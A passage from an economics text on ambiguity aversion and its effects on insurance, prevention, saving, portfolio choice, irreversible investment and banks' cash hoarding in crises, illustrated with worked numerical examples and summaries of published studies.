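in expected utility, because it has to do without that unit whether or not the loss happens. The most it will pay for one more unit of money in the event of the loss is p̂u′(50)/C. The most it will pay to reduce the chance of the loss slightly is [u(100) − u(50)]/C, multiplied by the size of the reduction.

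| | Averages its forecasts | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss it acts on | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Utility cost of one unit paid in advance | 0.0130 | 0.0142 |
| Price for one unit of money if the loss happens | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Price for one percentage point less risk | 0.53 | 0.49 |

When pessimism leads a household to put the chance of a loss at 0.42 instead of 0.30, the expected utility it loses by paying in advance rises 9 percent, because it thinks it more likely that it will be poor and will miss the money. Self-insurance still becomes more attractive, because money that arrives only after a loss is worth 40 percent more to the household. Self-protection brings no such gain, since lowering the chance of loss by one percentage point saves 0.01 × log 2, or 0.0069, in expected utility, whether the chance falls from 30 to 29 percent or from 42 to 41. The household therefore spends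 less on self-protection, because paying in advance reduces its expected utility more than before.

The same pessimism makes the household willing to pay more to eliminate the risk. It would give up 22.3 of its 100 for a guarantee against the loss, compared with 18.8 for the household that averages its forecasts. Alary and colleagues show that any ambiguity-averse person would pay more, because removing the risk also removes the ambiguity.

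### Ambiguity in one state

Alary and colleagues assume the ambiguity is concentrated in one state of the world. The household does not know how likely that state is, but it knows the odds of each other state if that one does not occur. This is always true with two possible outcomes, as in the example. With three or more, the assumption is restrictive, and the results also depend on how bad the ambiguous state is compared with the others.

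Suppose a household does not know how likely its car is to break down. If the car does not break down, the household will have 100 with probability 0.8 or, after a disaster, 20 with probability 0.2. With logarithmic utility, it values this gamble the same as a sure 72.5. If a breakdown would leave it with 80, it prefers a breakdown to the gamble, so a higher chance of a breakdown raises its expected utility. An ambiguity-averse household therefore acts as though a breakdown were less likely and pays less to insure against it.

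If a breakdown would leave the household with 65, it pays more for both self-insurance and self-protection. A breakdown now makes the household worse off, so it acts as though breakdowns were more likely. But a unit of money is worth less to it at 65 than on average across the gamble, where the disaster makes money very valuable. Greater pessimism about breakdowns therefore reduces the expected utility it gives up by paying in advance. This effect reverses when a breakdown would leave it with about 55.6, where marginal utility equals its average in the gamble. Below that level, the household behaves as in the first example, paying more to make the loss smaller and less to make it rarer.

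When the ambiguity is not concentrated in one state, even the result for self-insurance can fail. The household whose employer was about to choose between a fixed salary of 75 and a commission of 160 or 40 is an example. Suppose it could buy cover that pays out if its income is 40. As before, ambiguity aversion shifts weight to the fixed salary, under which its income cannot be 40, so the household values the cover less. With φ(x) = −exp(−5x), the most it will pay for a marginal unit falls from 0.43 to 0.37.

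### When prevention works best

In the first example, self-protection lowered both forecasts by one percentage point, from 10 to 9 percent and from 50 to 49 percent. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, assumed instead that prevention reduces every forecast by the same proportion, and found that ambiguity aversion then increases prevention. The two results are consistent because they describe different kinds of prevention. In the table below, each kind lowers the average chance of the loss by one percentage point, so a household that averages its forecasts would pay 0.53 for any of them.

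| Effect of prevention | Optimistic forecast | Pessimistic forecast | Price if ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points off both | 10% → 9% | 50% → 49% | 0.49 |
| Same proportion off both | 10% → 9.7% | 50% → 48.3% | 0.68 |
| Works only if the optimistic forecast is right | 10% → 8% | 50% → 50% | 0.20 |
| Works only if the pessimistic forecast is right | 10% → 10% | 50% → 48% | 0.78 |

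Alary and colleagues prove a general rule behind these numbers. For any concave φ and any weights on the forecasts, ambiguity aversion raises effort if and only if extra effort is worth more under the forecasts that give lower expected utility. A proportional reduction meets this condition. It makes both the benefit of effort and the extra pain of having paid when the loss comes anyway proportional to the chance of the loss. At the level of effort that a household averaging its forecasts would choose, the benefit must exceed the extra pain, since it also has to cover the cost of paying when no loss occurs. The net gain is therefore greatest under the pessimistic forecast.

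In the example, ambiguity aversion favours prevention even if prevention lowers the pessimistic forecast only slightly more than the optimistic one. A measure that takes 1.15 points off the pessimistic forecast and 0.85 off the optimistic one is worth about the same to both households. The finding that ambiguity aversion discourages prevention is therefore rather fragile.

The right assumption depends on the measure. A vaccine usually prevents a certain share of infections, so it saves more people when the disease is common, as in Snow's model. Replacing one faulty wire removes the same risk however dangerous the rest of the house is, so it lowers every forecast of the fire risk by the same number of percentage points. A low flood wall may work only if the optimistic forecast of river levels is right. Berger considers it natural for effort to reduce ambiguity and implausible for effort to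 increase it. That seems right for vaccines, but flood walls and untested remedies are ordinary cases in which prevention helps least in the worst scenario.

There is little laboratory evidence on prevention. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity had only a weak effect on how much people valued self-insurance or self-protection. Bajtelsmit, Coats and Thistle (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices*, found that people were more likely to buy insurance when the chance of a loss rose ambiguously. When they could not buy insurance, they spent more on precaution when the chance of a loss was known than when it was ambiguous. This is what one would expect if prevention lowers every forecast of the loss probability by the same number of percentage points.

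### Paying before the danger comes

Snow, like Alary and colleagues, assumes that the household takes preventive measures at the same time as it faces the loss. Berger points out that people often take them much earlier, for example by exercising when young to make a heart attack in old age less likely. The sacrifice then comes out of today's budget, which the doubtful probabilities do not affect, so pessimism no longer makes it larger.

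Suppose the household has 100 today, will have 100 or 50 next period, does not discount the future and does not save. If it averages its forecasts, it will pay 0.69 today to lower the probability of the loss by one percentage point in both. An ambiguity-averse household with φ(x) = −exp(−5x) will pay the same amount, because its ambiguity aversion does not change the weight it puts on next period's utility (the factor A in the saving problem is 1). If ambiguity aversion decreases as the household becomes better off, as with φ(x) = log(x − 4), A is above 1 and the household will pay 0.74. If ambiguity aversion increases, as with φ(x) = −(4.8 − x)², it will pay 0.66.

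Berger proves this in general for prevention that lowers every forecast by the same number of percentage points. Decreasing ambiguity aversion, the condition he associates with ambiguity prudence, leads to more prevention, and constant ambiguity aversion leaves it unchanged. Even a maxmin household spends the same on prevention as one that averages its forecasts. If prevention instead reduces every forecast by the same proportion, even constant ambiguity aversion increases it. In the example, the price the household will pay today for such a reduction rises from 0.69 to 0.97.

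An ambiguity-averse person may therefore spend less than others on preventing a loss this year but at least as much on preventing one in thirty years. Berger's result assumes that people have decreasing or constant ambiguity aversion, and the evidence on that is no better for prevention than for saving.

### Deductibles

Market insurance is a form of self-insurance because it makes the loss smaller but not less likely. When there is only one possible loss, ambiguity aversion always increases the cover people buy at a given price, provided they are sure the insurer will pay.

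Suppose the household can insure part of its possible loss of 50 at 0.36 per unit of cover, 20 percent more than the average payout of 0.30. If it averages its forecasts, it buys 28.7 units and bears the other 21.3 itself, like a deductible. With φ(x) = −exp(−5x), it buys 38.7 units, which reduces the deductible to 11.3. As it buys cover, its welfare depends less on which of the two forecasts is right, so it becomes less pessimistic. Once it has bought all the cover it wants, it acts as though the chance of the loss were 0.33, down from 0.42 before it bought any.

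At a fair price of 0.30, both households would insure the whole loss. Ren, in *Three Essays on Insurance Demand for Ambiguous Atemporal and Temporal Risks*, shows that full insurance is optimal under ambiguity exactly when the price is fair, as it is under risk. Ren also finds that when people can both save and buy insurance at an unfair price, slightly ambiguity-averse people with constant ambiguity aversion buy more cover and save less than ambiguity-neutral people. Many results on precautionary saving assume that people cannot insure their income, so these results may overstate how much people save when insurance is available.

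Real policies cover losses of many sizes. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1971 that, if the price depends only on the average payout, the best policy has a straight deductible, meaning the customer bears every loss up to a fixed amount and the insurer pays the rest. Alary and colleagues extend this to customers who do not know the chance of a loss but do know the distribution of its size. For any given premium, a straight deductible gives higher expected utility than other policies under every forecast, so customers prefer it however ambiguity-averse they are. Greater pessimism about the chance of a loss makes them want a lower deductible.

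The argument fails if customers are also unsure how large the loss will be. Alary and colleagues give the example of a customer with wealth of 3 who may lose 1 or 2. Under the good forecast, a loss of 2 never happens, and under the bad one its chance is one half. The best policy pays 0.41 for the smaller loss and 1.63 for the larger, so the customer is left 0.59 poorer by the smaller loss but only 0.37 poorer by the larger. No straight deductible can do this, but the policy suits an ambiguity-averse customer because the larger loss is the one whose probability he is unsure of.

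### When the insurer may not pay

All these results assume that the insurer pays every valid claim, but in practice an insurer may go bankrupt or dispute a claim. Suppose the household knows its chance of losing 50 is 0.3, and an insurer offers to cover the whole loss. The household will pay up to 18.8 for the policy if the insurer is certain to pay, and up to 16.5 if the insurer is known to reject one valid claim in ten at random.

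Suppose instead that the household thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the insurer always pays and a 10 percent chance that it is a fraud and never does. The average chance of rejection is the same, so a household that averages its forecasts will still pay up to 16.5. An ambiguity-averse household with φ(x) = −exp(−5x) will pay only up to 14.7. If the policy costs 15, ambiguity aversion will therefore keep it uninsured, although the same aversion would have led it to buy more cover if its doubts had been about the loss.

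Whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers demand for insurance therefore depends on whether people are unsure about the chance of a loss or about the insurer. Insurance protects a household from ambiguity about the chance of a loss but exposes it to any ambiguity about whether the insurer will pay. If the insurer rejects a known share of claims, full cover reduces the household's chance of bearing the loss by a fixed proportion, as prevention does in Snow's model. Ambiguity about the chance of a loss should then make ambiguity-averse people keener to buy cover, even if it is somewhat unreliable.

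Peter and Ying (2020), in *Do you trust your insurer?*, prove that when buyers are unsure whether the insurer will pay, ambiguity aversion lowers their demand for insurance, and greater aversion lowers it further. More pessimism or ambiguity about the insurer can raise or lower demand, and they give conditions under which demand falls. Self-insurance can also be unreliable. Zerbo (2024) finds that people always prefer market insurance to self-insurance when the effectiveness of self-insurance is ambiguous, but still prefer self-insurance when its effectiveness is merely risky. So distrust may affect where people get protection more than how much they want, and a household that distrusts insurers may build up savings instead.

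Biener, Landmann and Santana, in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, tested how doubts about the insurer affect demand for insurance in a 2013 experiment with 816 people in 42 villages in the Philippines. In each of six rounds, participants received 210 pesos, nearly a day's minimum wage on a farm, and could insure against a 30 percent chance of losing 150. When the insurer was certain to pay, insurance cost 60 pesos and 87.9 percent bought it. When participants knew that the insurer would fail to pay one claim in ten, insurance cost 50 pesos and 70.7 percent bought it, even though the insurer's markup was lower.

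In another group, a ball drawn from a bag of ten determined whether the insurer paid, and participants did not know how many of the balls meant default. An assistant had filled the bag blindly from a larger one in which a tenth of the balls meant default. In this group, 56.3 percent bought insurance, 14.5 points fewer than in the group that knew the odds. This drop is nearly as large as the one caused by the known risk of default, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.06).

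Biener and colleagues point out that pessimistic beliefs would have the same effect as ambiguity aversion, and their data suggest that beliefs played a large part. On average, participants guessed that about 2.5 of the ten balls meant default, although the expected number was one. Even the lowest number they thought possible averaged about 1.6. If one claim in four went unpaid, the policy would pay out 34 pesos on average, which is poor value at a price of 50 pesos whatever one's attitude to ambiguity. Uptake fell more among people who had avoided ambiguous lotteries, by 18 points, but the difference from the others was not statistically significant.

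The effect of the unknown odds showed no clear trend over the six rounds, although participants could talk to each other after the first. People who suffered a loss and received their payout were 4 percentage points more likely to buy insurance afterwards. But their neighbours' experiences had no detectable effect on participants' choices, which suggests that a new insurer cannot easily earn a village's trust by paying a few claims.

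### Farmers and rainfall insurance

Index insurance is a natural place to look for such doubts in the field. Ordinary crop insurance is expensive to run in poor regions, because someone has to check how much each farmer lost and whether he was careless. Index insurance instead pays when a public measure, such as rainfall at a nearby gauge, falls below a set level. But a farmer's crop may fail even when the gauge records enough rain, and he then has no harvest and no payout, and has still paid the premium.

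Suppose a farmer has 100 and knows he has a 0.3 chance of losing 50 of it. A policy that costs 15 pays 50 whenever the gauge shows a drought, which also has a chance of 0.3. If the gauge matches his field perfectly, the policy leaves him with a sure 85. If the gauge is unrelated to his field, the policy is a gamble on the weather, and with logarithmic utility his position is worth 77.7, compared with 81.2 without insurance. A farmer who finds the two cases equally likely and averages them values his position with the policy at 81.3, so he would just about buy it. An ambiguity-averse farmer with the same beliefs and φ(x) = −exp(−5x) values it at 80.9 and would not buy. The price is fair, and both farmers would buy if they were sure that the gauge matched the field.

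Bryan (2019), in *Ambiguity aversion decreases the impact of partial insurance*, similarly argues that ambiguity-averse African farmers struggle to work out whether rainfall insurance reduces their risk at all, most of all with new technologies. A farmer who has grown the same maize for twenty years knows how it fares in a dry spell. With a new variety, he may not know whether drought is the main danger, so he cannot tell how often the policy would pay out when he needed it. Offering insurance with new seed may therefore do little to persuade the farmers who are most wary of the seed.

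Bryan's evidence agrees with the theory, but nobody had randomly varied how much the farmers knew, so he had to compare ambiguity-averse farmers with others. The two groups may also differ in education or in how they see new products, which could affect their demand for insurance. Biener and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the ambiguity themselves, though the sums at stake were much smaller than the value of a harvest.

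Serfilippi, Carter and Guirkinger report that Elabed and Carter (2015) also found that ambiguity aversion sharply reduces demand for index insurance. Their own work suggests another explanation, that people put a special value on certainty. In their games, cotton farmers in Burkina Faso greatly valued a contract presented as a rebate on the premium. The premium in an ordinary contract is certain while the payout is not, so a farmer who overvalues certainty will find the contract unattractive even if he knows all the odds. This could explain why so many of the Filipino villagers turned down a policy with a known one-in-ten chance of default, and may account for some of what economists have attributed to ambiguity in index insurance.

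## When ambiguity aversion means less saving, investing or trading

Savings, like insurance, can fail to protect people. A bank may collapse, inflation may reduce the value of a deposit, or a government may freeze an account. The households in the earlier examples could save safely and were unsure only about their income. An ambiguity-averse household that doubts the safety of its savings may save less. Similar doubts about shares or a new factory can stop people from investing in them at all.

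### Doubts about the return on saving

Suppose a household has 100 today, has no income next period and does not discount the future. Its bank promises to pay back 1.05 for each unit saved, but the household thinks it might get back as little as 0.90. With maxmin preferences, it plans for 0.90.

A lower return pulls saving in two directions. Each unit saved buys less later, which is a reason to spend more now. But the household is also poorer over the two periods together, which is a reason to spend less now. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, written ψ, determines which effect is larger. If utility is a power function, the household saves

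s = 100 × R^(ψ−1) / (1 + R^(ψ−1))

where R is the return it plans for.

| Elasticity ψ | Saving if it trusts the 1.05 | Saving if it plans for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 49.4 | 51.3 |

A household with an elasticity of 2 readily shifts consumption between periods, so if it distrusts the bank, it consumes more now and saves less. A household with an elasticity of 0.5 wants similar amounts in both periods, so it saves more to make up for the loss it fears. The household in the earlier examples has logarithmic utility, which has an elasticity of 1, so it would save 50 whatever it thought of the bank.

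Garces and Shen (2024), in *Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment*, find the same threshold for an investor who trades continuously and doubts his model of the market. If he cannot sell short, greater ambiguity aversion lowers his consumption when his relative risk aversion is above 1 and raises it when his risk aversion is below 1. Because he has power utility, his elasticity of intertemporal substitution is one divided by his relative risk aversion.

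### The general condition

Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2022), in *Robust Comparative Statics for the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, give a condition that covers almost any shock to a saver's future. Let c be consumption today and v the value to the household of everything that comes later, given what it saves. When a shock raises v, today's consumption changes in the direction given by

sign of the change in c = sign of (1 − εψ)

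and a shock that lowers v has the opposite effect. Here ψ is the percentage by which the ratio of v to c rises when future value becomes one percent cheaper relative to consumption today. The other symbol, ε, compares two effects of the shock. It is the percentage change in v_w, the value of one more unit saved, divided by the percentage change in v itself.

If ψ is constant, the formula follows in two steps:

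1. At the best plan, c = k × v × v_w^(−ψ), where k depends only on patience.
2. Suppose a shock lowers v by 1 percent and v_w by ε percent. The right-hand side then changes by about −(1 − εψ) percent. Consumption moves in the same direction, though by less, because a change in saving also changes v.

Flynn and colleagues prove that v falls when a person becomes more averse to ambiguity or when a maxmin decision-maker adds priors to his set. Both changes therefore affect saving in the same way as other bad news about the future, and they raise it only if εψ is below 1.

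In the bank example ε is 1, because a 1 percent lower return reduces both v and v_w by 1 percent, so only ψ matters. If the household instead trusts its bank and plans for a lower income, v falls but a unit saved still pays back as much as before. Then ε is 0 and consumption falls whatever ψ is. This is why distrust of income usually raises saving. The household with steeply increasing ambiguity aversion was an exception because doubt also made saving another unit less valuable to it.

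Most savers also have an income. Suppose the household has 100 now and will certainly earn 50 next period, and ψ is 0.5. It saves 25.3 if it trusts the return of 1.05 and 24.3 if it plans for 0.90. Distrust therefore lowers saving, whereas it raised saving at the same elasticity when the household had no income. A low return now makes the household poorer by less, because much of its later consumption comes from wages, but each unit saved loses as much value as before. Here ε is about 2.9 and εψ about 1.4.

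Flynn and colleagues note that estimates of the elasticity ψ range from above 1 to well below zero, so nobody can say with confidence whether retired people living on their wealth would save more or less if they distrusted the place where they keep it. For wage earners, such distrust probably lowers saving over a wider range of ψ.

These results assume that the household can save only at the bank. If it could also hold cash, which pays back 1.00, the maxmin household with no income would put all its savings into cash and save 50 at any elasticity. Its total saving would differ by about 1 from when it trusted the bank, but the bank would lose the whole deposit.

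### Prices at which nobody trades

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied how ambiguity aversion can keep an investor from trading. For example, an asset pays either 100 or nothing, and an investor who judges each trade by its worst case knows only that the chance of the 100 is between 0.4 and 0.6. If he buys, the worst case is a chance of 0.4, so the asset is worth 40 on average. If he sells it short, he owes 100 when the asset pays, so the worst case is a chance of 0.6 and an average cost of 60. He therefore buys below 40, sells short above 60, and does not trade at prices in between.

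An investor who maximises expected utility stays out of an asset at only one price. If the asset pays 100 or nothing and he puts the chance of 100 at 0.5, he trades at least a little at any price other than 50, buying at 49 and selling short at 51. Risk aversion limits how much he trades, but a very small position carries hardly any risk compared with its expected profit. An ambiguity-averse investor can stay out over a range of prices because he is pessimistic about either trade, and so puts the chance of 100 lower when he considers buying than when he considers selling short.

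Dow and Werlang modelled this with probabilities that need not add up to one. The investor gives a weight of 0.4 to the asset paying and 0.4 to its not paying, and the missing 0.2 represents his doubt. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) write the range for an asset X as I(X) to −I(−X). In the example, I(X) is the lowest expected payoff, 40, and −I(−X) is the highest, 60. Dow and Werlang (1988) had already shown in a working paper that the range widens as the investor becomes more averse to uncertainty.

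Whether an ambiguity-averse investor avoids an ambiguous asset altogether depends on the model of ambiguity. Gollier (2009), in *Portfolio choices and asset prices*, proves that an investor with smooth preferences buys some of the asset whenever its average return exceeds the safe return, no matter how ambiguous the asset is or how much he dislikes ambiguity. If he holds none, his wealth is the same under every forecast, so he has no reason to be pessimistic.

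Suppose the price is 45, the investor has 100 and logarithmic utility, and he finds chances of 0.4 and 0.6 that the asset will pay off equally credible. If he averages the two chances, he invests 9.1 in the asset. With φ(x) = −exp(−5x) he invests 7.6, and with maxmin preferences he invests nothing.

Gollier adds a fixed cost of entering the market, such as the time it takes to open an account and learn how shares work. In the example, access to the asset is worth 0.50 to the investor who averages his forecasts and 0.42 to the one with φ(x) = −exp(−5x), so a cost of 0.45 would keep out only the second. Smooth ambiguity aversion can therefore explain why people own no shares, but only if entering the market has a fixed cost.

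### Ambiguity aversion and share ownership

Most American households own no shares, even though shares have higher average returns. In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether ambiguity aversion helps to explain this by surveying 3,258 people in a representative American panel. As in the LISS panel, respondents chose repeatedly between known and unknown odds, here using two boxes of coloured balls and a prize of $15. Of the respondents, 52 percent were averse to ambiguity, 10 percent were neutral and 38 percent preferred the unknown box.

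A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 2.0-percentage-point lower probability of owning shares, compared with an average of 23 percent. It was also associated with a 4.0-point lower share of financial assets in stocks, compared with an average of 51.4 percent among owners. These estimates control for wealth, income, age, education, risk aversion, trust and financial literacy, and they were larger among people who answered the check questions consistently.

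The effect is real but modest, since two percentage points can account for only a small part of the 77 percent who own no shares. Almost half of the respondents did not dislike ambiguity at all. The true effect may be larger, because a few questions about coloured balls measure a person's attitude only roughly. In an earlier Dutch survey, reported in 2015, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found no significant link except among people who felt they knew little about future returns. The link in the American data was also stronger among people who knew less about the stock market. This makes sense if people's attitude to ambiguity matters only when they find returns ambiguous.

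The kinds of shares people owned are better evidence that the survey measured something other than risk aversion. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own foreign shares and more likely to own shares in the company they worked for. Risk aversion should have the opposite effects, because foreign shares spread risk, while people who own shares in their employer can lose their jobs and savings in the same bankruptcy. People seem to prefer investments they feel they understand, even when those investments are riskier.

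During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, share owners who were more averse to ambiguity were more likely to sell. In Dow and Werlang's model, investors may sell like this even if their average forecast doesn't change. An investor who puts the chance of a payoff between 0.48 and 0.52 will hold the asset at a price of 45. If a crisis widens his range to between 0.4 and 0.6, he will sell his entire holding at that price.

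### Waiting to build

Buying a share is easy to undo, but a firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back. It can, however, wait before deciding whether to build. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki 2002, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2007) compares how risk and ambiguity affect this decision for a risk-neutral firm with maxmin preferences.

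In their simplest example, a firm owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The factory costs 100 and the interest rate is zero. If the firm builds now, it earns 25 this period, and next period it earns 160 in a boom or 60 in a slump. If it waits, it loses the 25 but can skip the factory in a slump. If the chance of a boom is known to be 0.5, building now is worth 25 − 100 + 110 = 35 and waiting is worth 0.5 × (160 − 100) = 30, so the firm builds. The table shows what happens if profits become riskier or the chance of a boom becomes ambiguous.

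| Situation | Build now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of boom 0.5, profit 160 or 60 | 35 | 30 | Build |
| Chance of boom 0.5, profit 180 or 40 | 35 | 40 | Wait |
| Chance of boom between 0.3 and 0.7, profit 160 or 60 | 15 | 18 | Wait |

Both changes delay the factory, but for different reasons. Risk raises the value of the patent from 35 to 40, because a firm that waits gains from bigger booms and avoids the deeper slumps. Ambiguity halves the patent's value to 18, but it still delays the factory because pessimism lowers the value of building more than the value of waiting. Each 0.1 reduction in the probability of a boom lowers the value of building by 10 (0.1 times the difference between 160 and 60) and the value of waiting by only 6.

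Nishimura and Ozaki then let profits change continuously over time. Profits π grow at an average rate μ with volatility σ, and the firm discounts the future at the rate ρ. It suspects that the growth rate could be anywhere between μ − κσ and μ + κσ, so κ measures its doubt. A finished factory is then worth

W = π/(ρ − μ + κσ)

to the firm. The firm builds once W reaches aI/(a − 1), where I is the cost of the factory and a is the positive solution of ½σ²x(x − 1) + (μ − κσ)x − ρ = 0.

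Suppose μ is 2 percent, σ is 20 percent, ρ is 6 percent and I is 100. A firm that trusts its model builds when the factory is worth 237, which takes a yearly profit of 9.5. If κ is 0.1, so that growth might be zero, the firm builds when it values the factory at 177. This threshold is lower, but the firm also values the same profits much less, so reaching it takes a yearly profit of 10.6. A firm with these doubts would therefore wait at a yearly profit of 10, when a firm that trusts its model would build.

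Ambiguity aversion can delay a decision or speed it up. Nishimura and Ozaki find that more ambiguity makes a firm wait longer before investing the 100, whereas in their earlier work on job search it makes a worker accept a lower wage and stop searching sooner. Taking a job ends the worker's uncertainty about future offers, while building a factory exposes the firm to uncertainty about future profits. In both cases, the ambiguity-averse decision maker chooses the option that involves less uncertainty.

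### Buying more of an ambiguous asset

In all these cases, people who dislike ambiguity avoid what they are unsure about, but Gollier (2011) shows that they can also buy more of it.

His counterexample in the 2009 version has an investor with wealth of 2 and a safe asset that pays no interest. Each extra unit of wealth adds 1 unit of utility until wealth reaches 3, and 0.3 after that. The investor can also buy an asset with two possible forecasts, which he thinks are 95 and 5 percent likely.

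| Forecast | Chance that it is right | Possible returns per unit invested |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 95% | −1 (20%), 0 (20%), 1 (60%) |
| Unlikely | 5% | −1 (20%), −0.25 (15%), 0.75 (35%), 1.25 (30%) |

Both forecasts have an average return of 0.4, but the unlikely one is riskier. An ambiguity-neutral investor puts 1 into the asset. If the best return under the likely forecast occurs, he ends up with exactly 3, and investing more would bring little extra utility.

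At this level of investment, expected utility is 2.40 under the likely forecast and 2.35 under the unlikely one, so ambiguity aversion shifts weight towards the unlikely forecast. Under that forecast, a return of 0.75 would leave him with only 2.75, which gives him a reason to invest more to reach 3. If he were sure of this forecast, he would invest 4/3. With φ(x) = −exp(−ηx), he invests more than 1 once η passes about 20. He invests 1.204 when η is 50, and the amount approaches 4/3 as η grows without limit.

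Gollier compares this to a Giffen good, a staple food that poor families buy more of when its price rises, because they can no longer afford better food. A worse forecast makes the asset less attractive but also makes the investor poorer, and the second effect can be larger. The household with an elasticity of 0.5 saved more in a doubtful bank for a similar reason.

Gollier calls such cases "a rare event". He proves that greater ambiguity aversion always reduces demand for the asset when the forecasts satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio order. Under this order, the chance of each return under a better forecast, divided by its chance under a worse one, never falls as the return rises. The asset that pays 100 or nothing meets this condition. If the forecasts satisfy only first-order stochastic dominance, relative risk aversion of at most 1 also guarantees this result, but Gollier finds this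 condition unconvincing because economists usually assume a higher value.

He also solves a more ordinary case, in which returns follow a normal distribution and the investor is unsure of their average. The investor's holding is then

m / (A × (σ² + (1 + γ)σ₀²))

where m is the best estimate of the average return above the safe rate, A is absolute risk aversion, σ is the standard deviation of returns, σ₀ is the standard deviation of his uncertainty about the average, and γ is his relative ambiguity aversion. If σ is 20 percent and σ₀ is 5 percent, raising γ from 0 to 10 reduces the holding by 37 percent.

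Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that an investor who uses robust control may hold a larger share of his wealth in risky assets than one who trusts his model. When there are two risky assets, an increase in his holding of one comes with a reduction in the other.

### What a reserve has to be like

Households may save more because they distrust their future income, but less if they also doubt that their savings will hold their value. A household that expects 100 or 50 next period, where the probability of 50 may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, saves 15.9 under maxmin preferences if it can count on getting its savings back. It saves 12.4 if it also fears losing a tenth of them, and 7.9 if it fears losing a fifth. With known odds and a safe bank it would save 11.0, so distrust lowers its saving once the feared loss exceeds about 13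 percent. Distrust therefore raises saving only if the household trusts its savings sufficiently more than the income they are meant to replace.

It also matters when the asset pays. Suppose an asset pays 1 if the local factory closes, and the chance of this is between 0.1 and 0.5. An investor with a safe income and maxmin preferences buys it only at a price below 0.10. A worker whose income would drop from 100 to 50 if the factory closed would pay up to 0.67 for his first unit, because the asset pays when his income falls. His doubts about the asset and about his wages concern the same event, so they offset each other. Shares in the factory have the opposite effect, because they lose value when he loses his job.

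The owner must also be able to spend the reserve or sell it quickly at a predictable price. Otherwise buying it is somewhat hard to reverse, like building the factory, and an ambiguity-averse saver has reason to put it off. Insured deposits and short-term bonds of a trusted government meet these conditions fairly well. Shares in one's own employer do not, yet the more ambiguity-averse Americans in the survey were more likely to own them.

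## Banks and firms that hoard cash in a crisis

In a financial crisis, assets that were easy to sell a month earlier may have no buyers. Banks and investors then stop lending to each other and hold on to cash, deposits at the central bank and government bonds. Economists call this a flight to quality. Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, explain such episodes with maxmin preferences. The banks in their model know how likely a crisis is, but not whether they will need money before or after the others. Each bank prepares for the case in which it comes last, so some banks hold money they don't use while others run short.

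### Two waves and a shared pool

Suppose many banks each hold 100 in cash, and a crisis can come in up to two waves. In the first wave, half of the banks suddenly need cash. In the second, the other half do. The chance of a first wave is 0.2 and the chance of both waves is 0.05, and everyone knows both numbers. The average bank therefore has a 0.1 chance of being in the first wave and a 0.025 chance of being in the second.

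The banks can help each other by pooling their cash and letting those hit by the first wave withdraw more than the 100 they put in. The amount these banks withdraw cannot depend on whether a second wave follows, because they need the money before anyone knows. If each withdraws c₁, the other half of the banks have c₂ = 200 − c₁ each.

Let the utility of cash in the crisis be logarithmic, and let a unit left over after the crisis be worth 0.004, which is 40 percent of what an extra unit is worth in the crisis to a bank with 100. The best plan then satisfies

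0.1/c₁ = 0.025/c₂ + 0.075 × 0.004

The left side is the value of paying one more unit to the banks hit first. The right side is the value of keeping it, either for the second wave or, if there is only one wave, for use after the crisis. The 0.075 is a bank's chance of escaping a crisis with one wave. The solution is c₁ ≈ 139.8 and c₂ ≈ 60.2. The first wave gets more because it is four times as likely as the second.

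### Everyone fears being last

Banks may have learned from past crises how often each wave comes, but a bank cannot learn from them which wave it will be in next time. Suppose each bank knows that its total chance of needing cash is 0.125, but thinks that its chance of being in the second wave could be up to 0.02 above or below the average of 0.025. Because banks in the second wave get less, a maxmin bank plans for a 0.045 chance of being in it, which leaves only a 0.08 chance of being in the first. The table shows the plans that banks agree on for different amounts of doubt.

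| Doubt about one's place | Chance of being first | Chance of being second | Cash if first | Cash if second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 139.8 | 60.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.035 | 121.1 | 78.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 104.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.0225 | 0.0775 | 0.0475 | 100 | 100 |

At a doubt of 0.0225, a bank gets the same in either wave, so it no longer cares which one hits it and more doubt has no further effect. Doubt would also have no effect if cash were plentiful. In the example, banks with 250 each would have no reason to fear being last, because no bank wants more than that during the crisis. Caballero and Krishnamurthy's flight to quality therefore requires both doubt and a shortage of cash, and doubt has a stronger effect when losses leave banks with less cash.

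A chance of 0.045 is plausible for any single bank, but it cannot be right for all of them, because every bank knows that the average has to be 0.025. If all the banks were right, the chance of a second wave would be 0.09, but it is known to be 0.05. Caballero and Krishnamurthy call this collective bias, because the banks together are guarding against something they all know to be impossible.

The bias is harmful because three in four crises have only one wave. In those crises, the banks in need get 104 each instead of 139.8, while the rest hold 96 each that they don't urgently need. Averaged over all the banks, they do about as well as if they had acted on the average probabilities but started with 95 each.

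### Would a central bank do better?

A central bank that wanted the best average outcome would move money from the second wave to the first, even if it knew no more than the banks and was just as averse to ambiguity. Any one bank planning for all of them would also choose 139.8, because individual banks' doubts about their places in the queue cancel out across the group.

One can object that the banks prefer their own plan. Judged by their worst-case beliefs, 104 is the best amount, so the central bank cannot make them feel safer beforehand. Caballero and Krishnamurthy reply that the central bank can still bring a gain if what the banks eventually receive counts at all, alongside how safe they feel. They also imagine the crisis repeating many times, with each bank drawing a new place in the queue each time. In the long run, each bank would then experience the average that the central bank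 uses.

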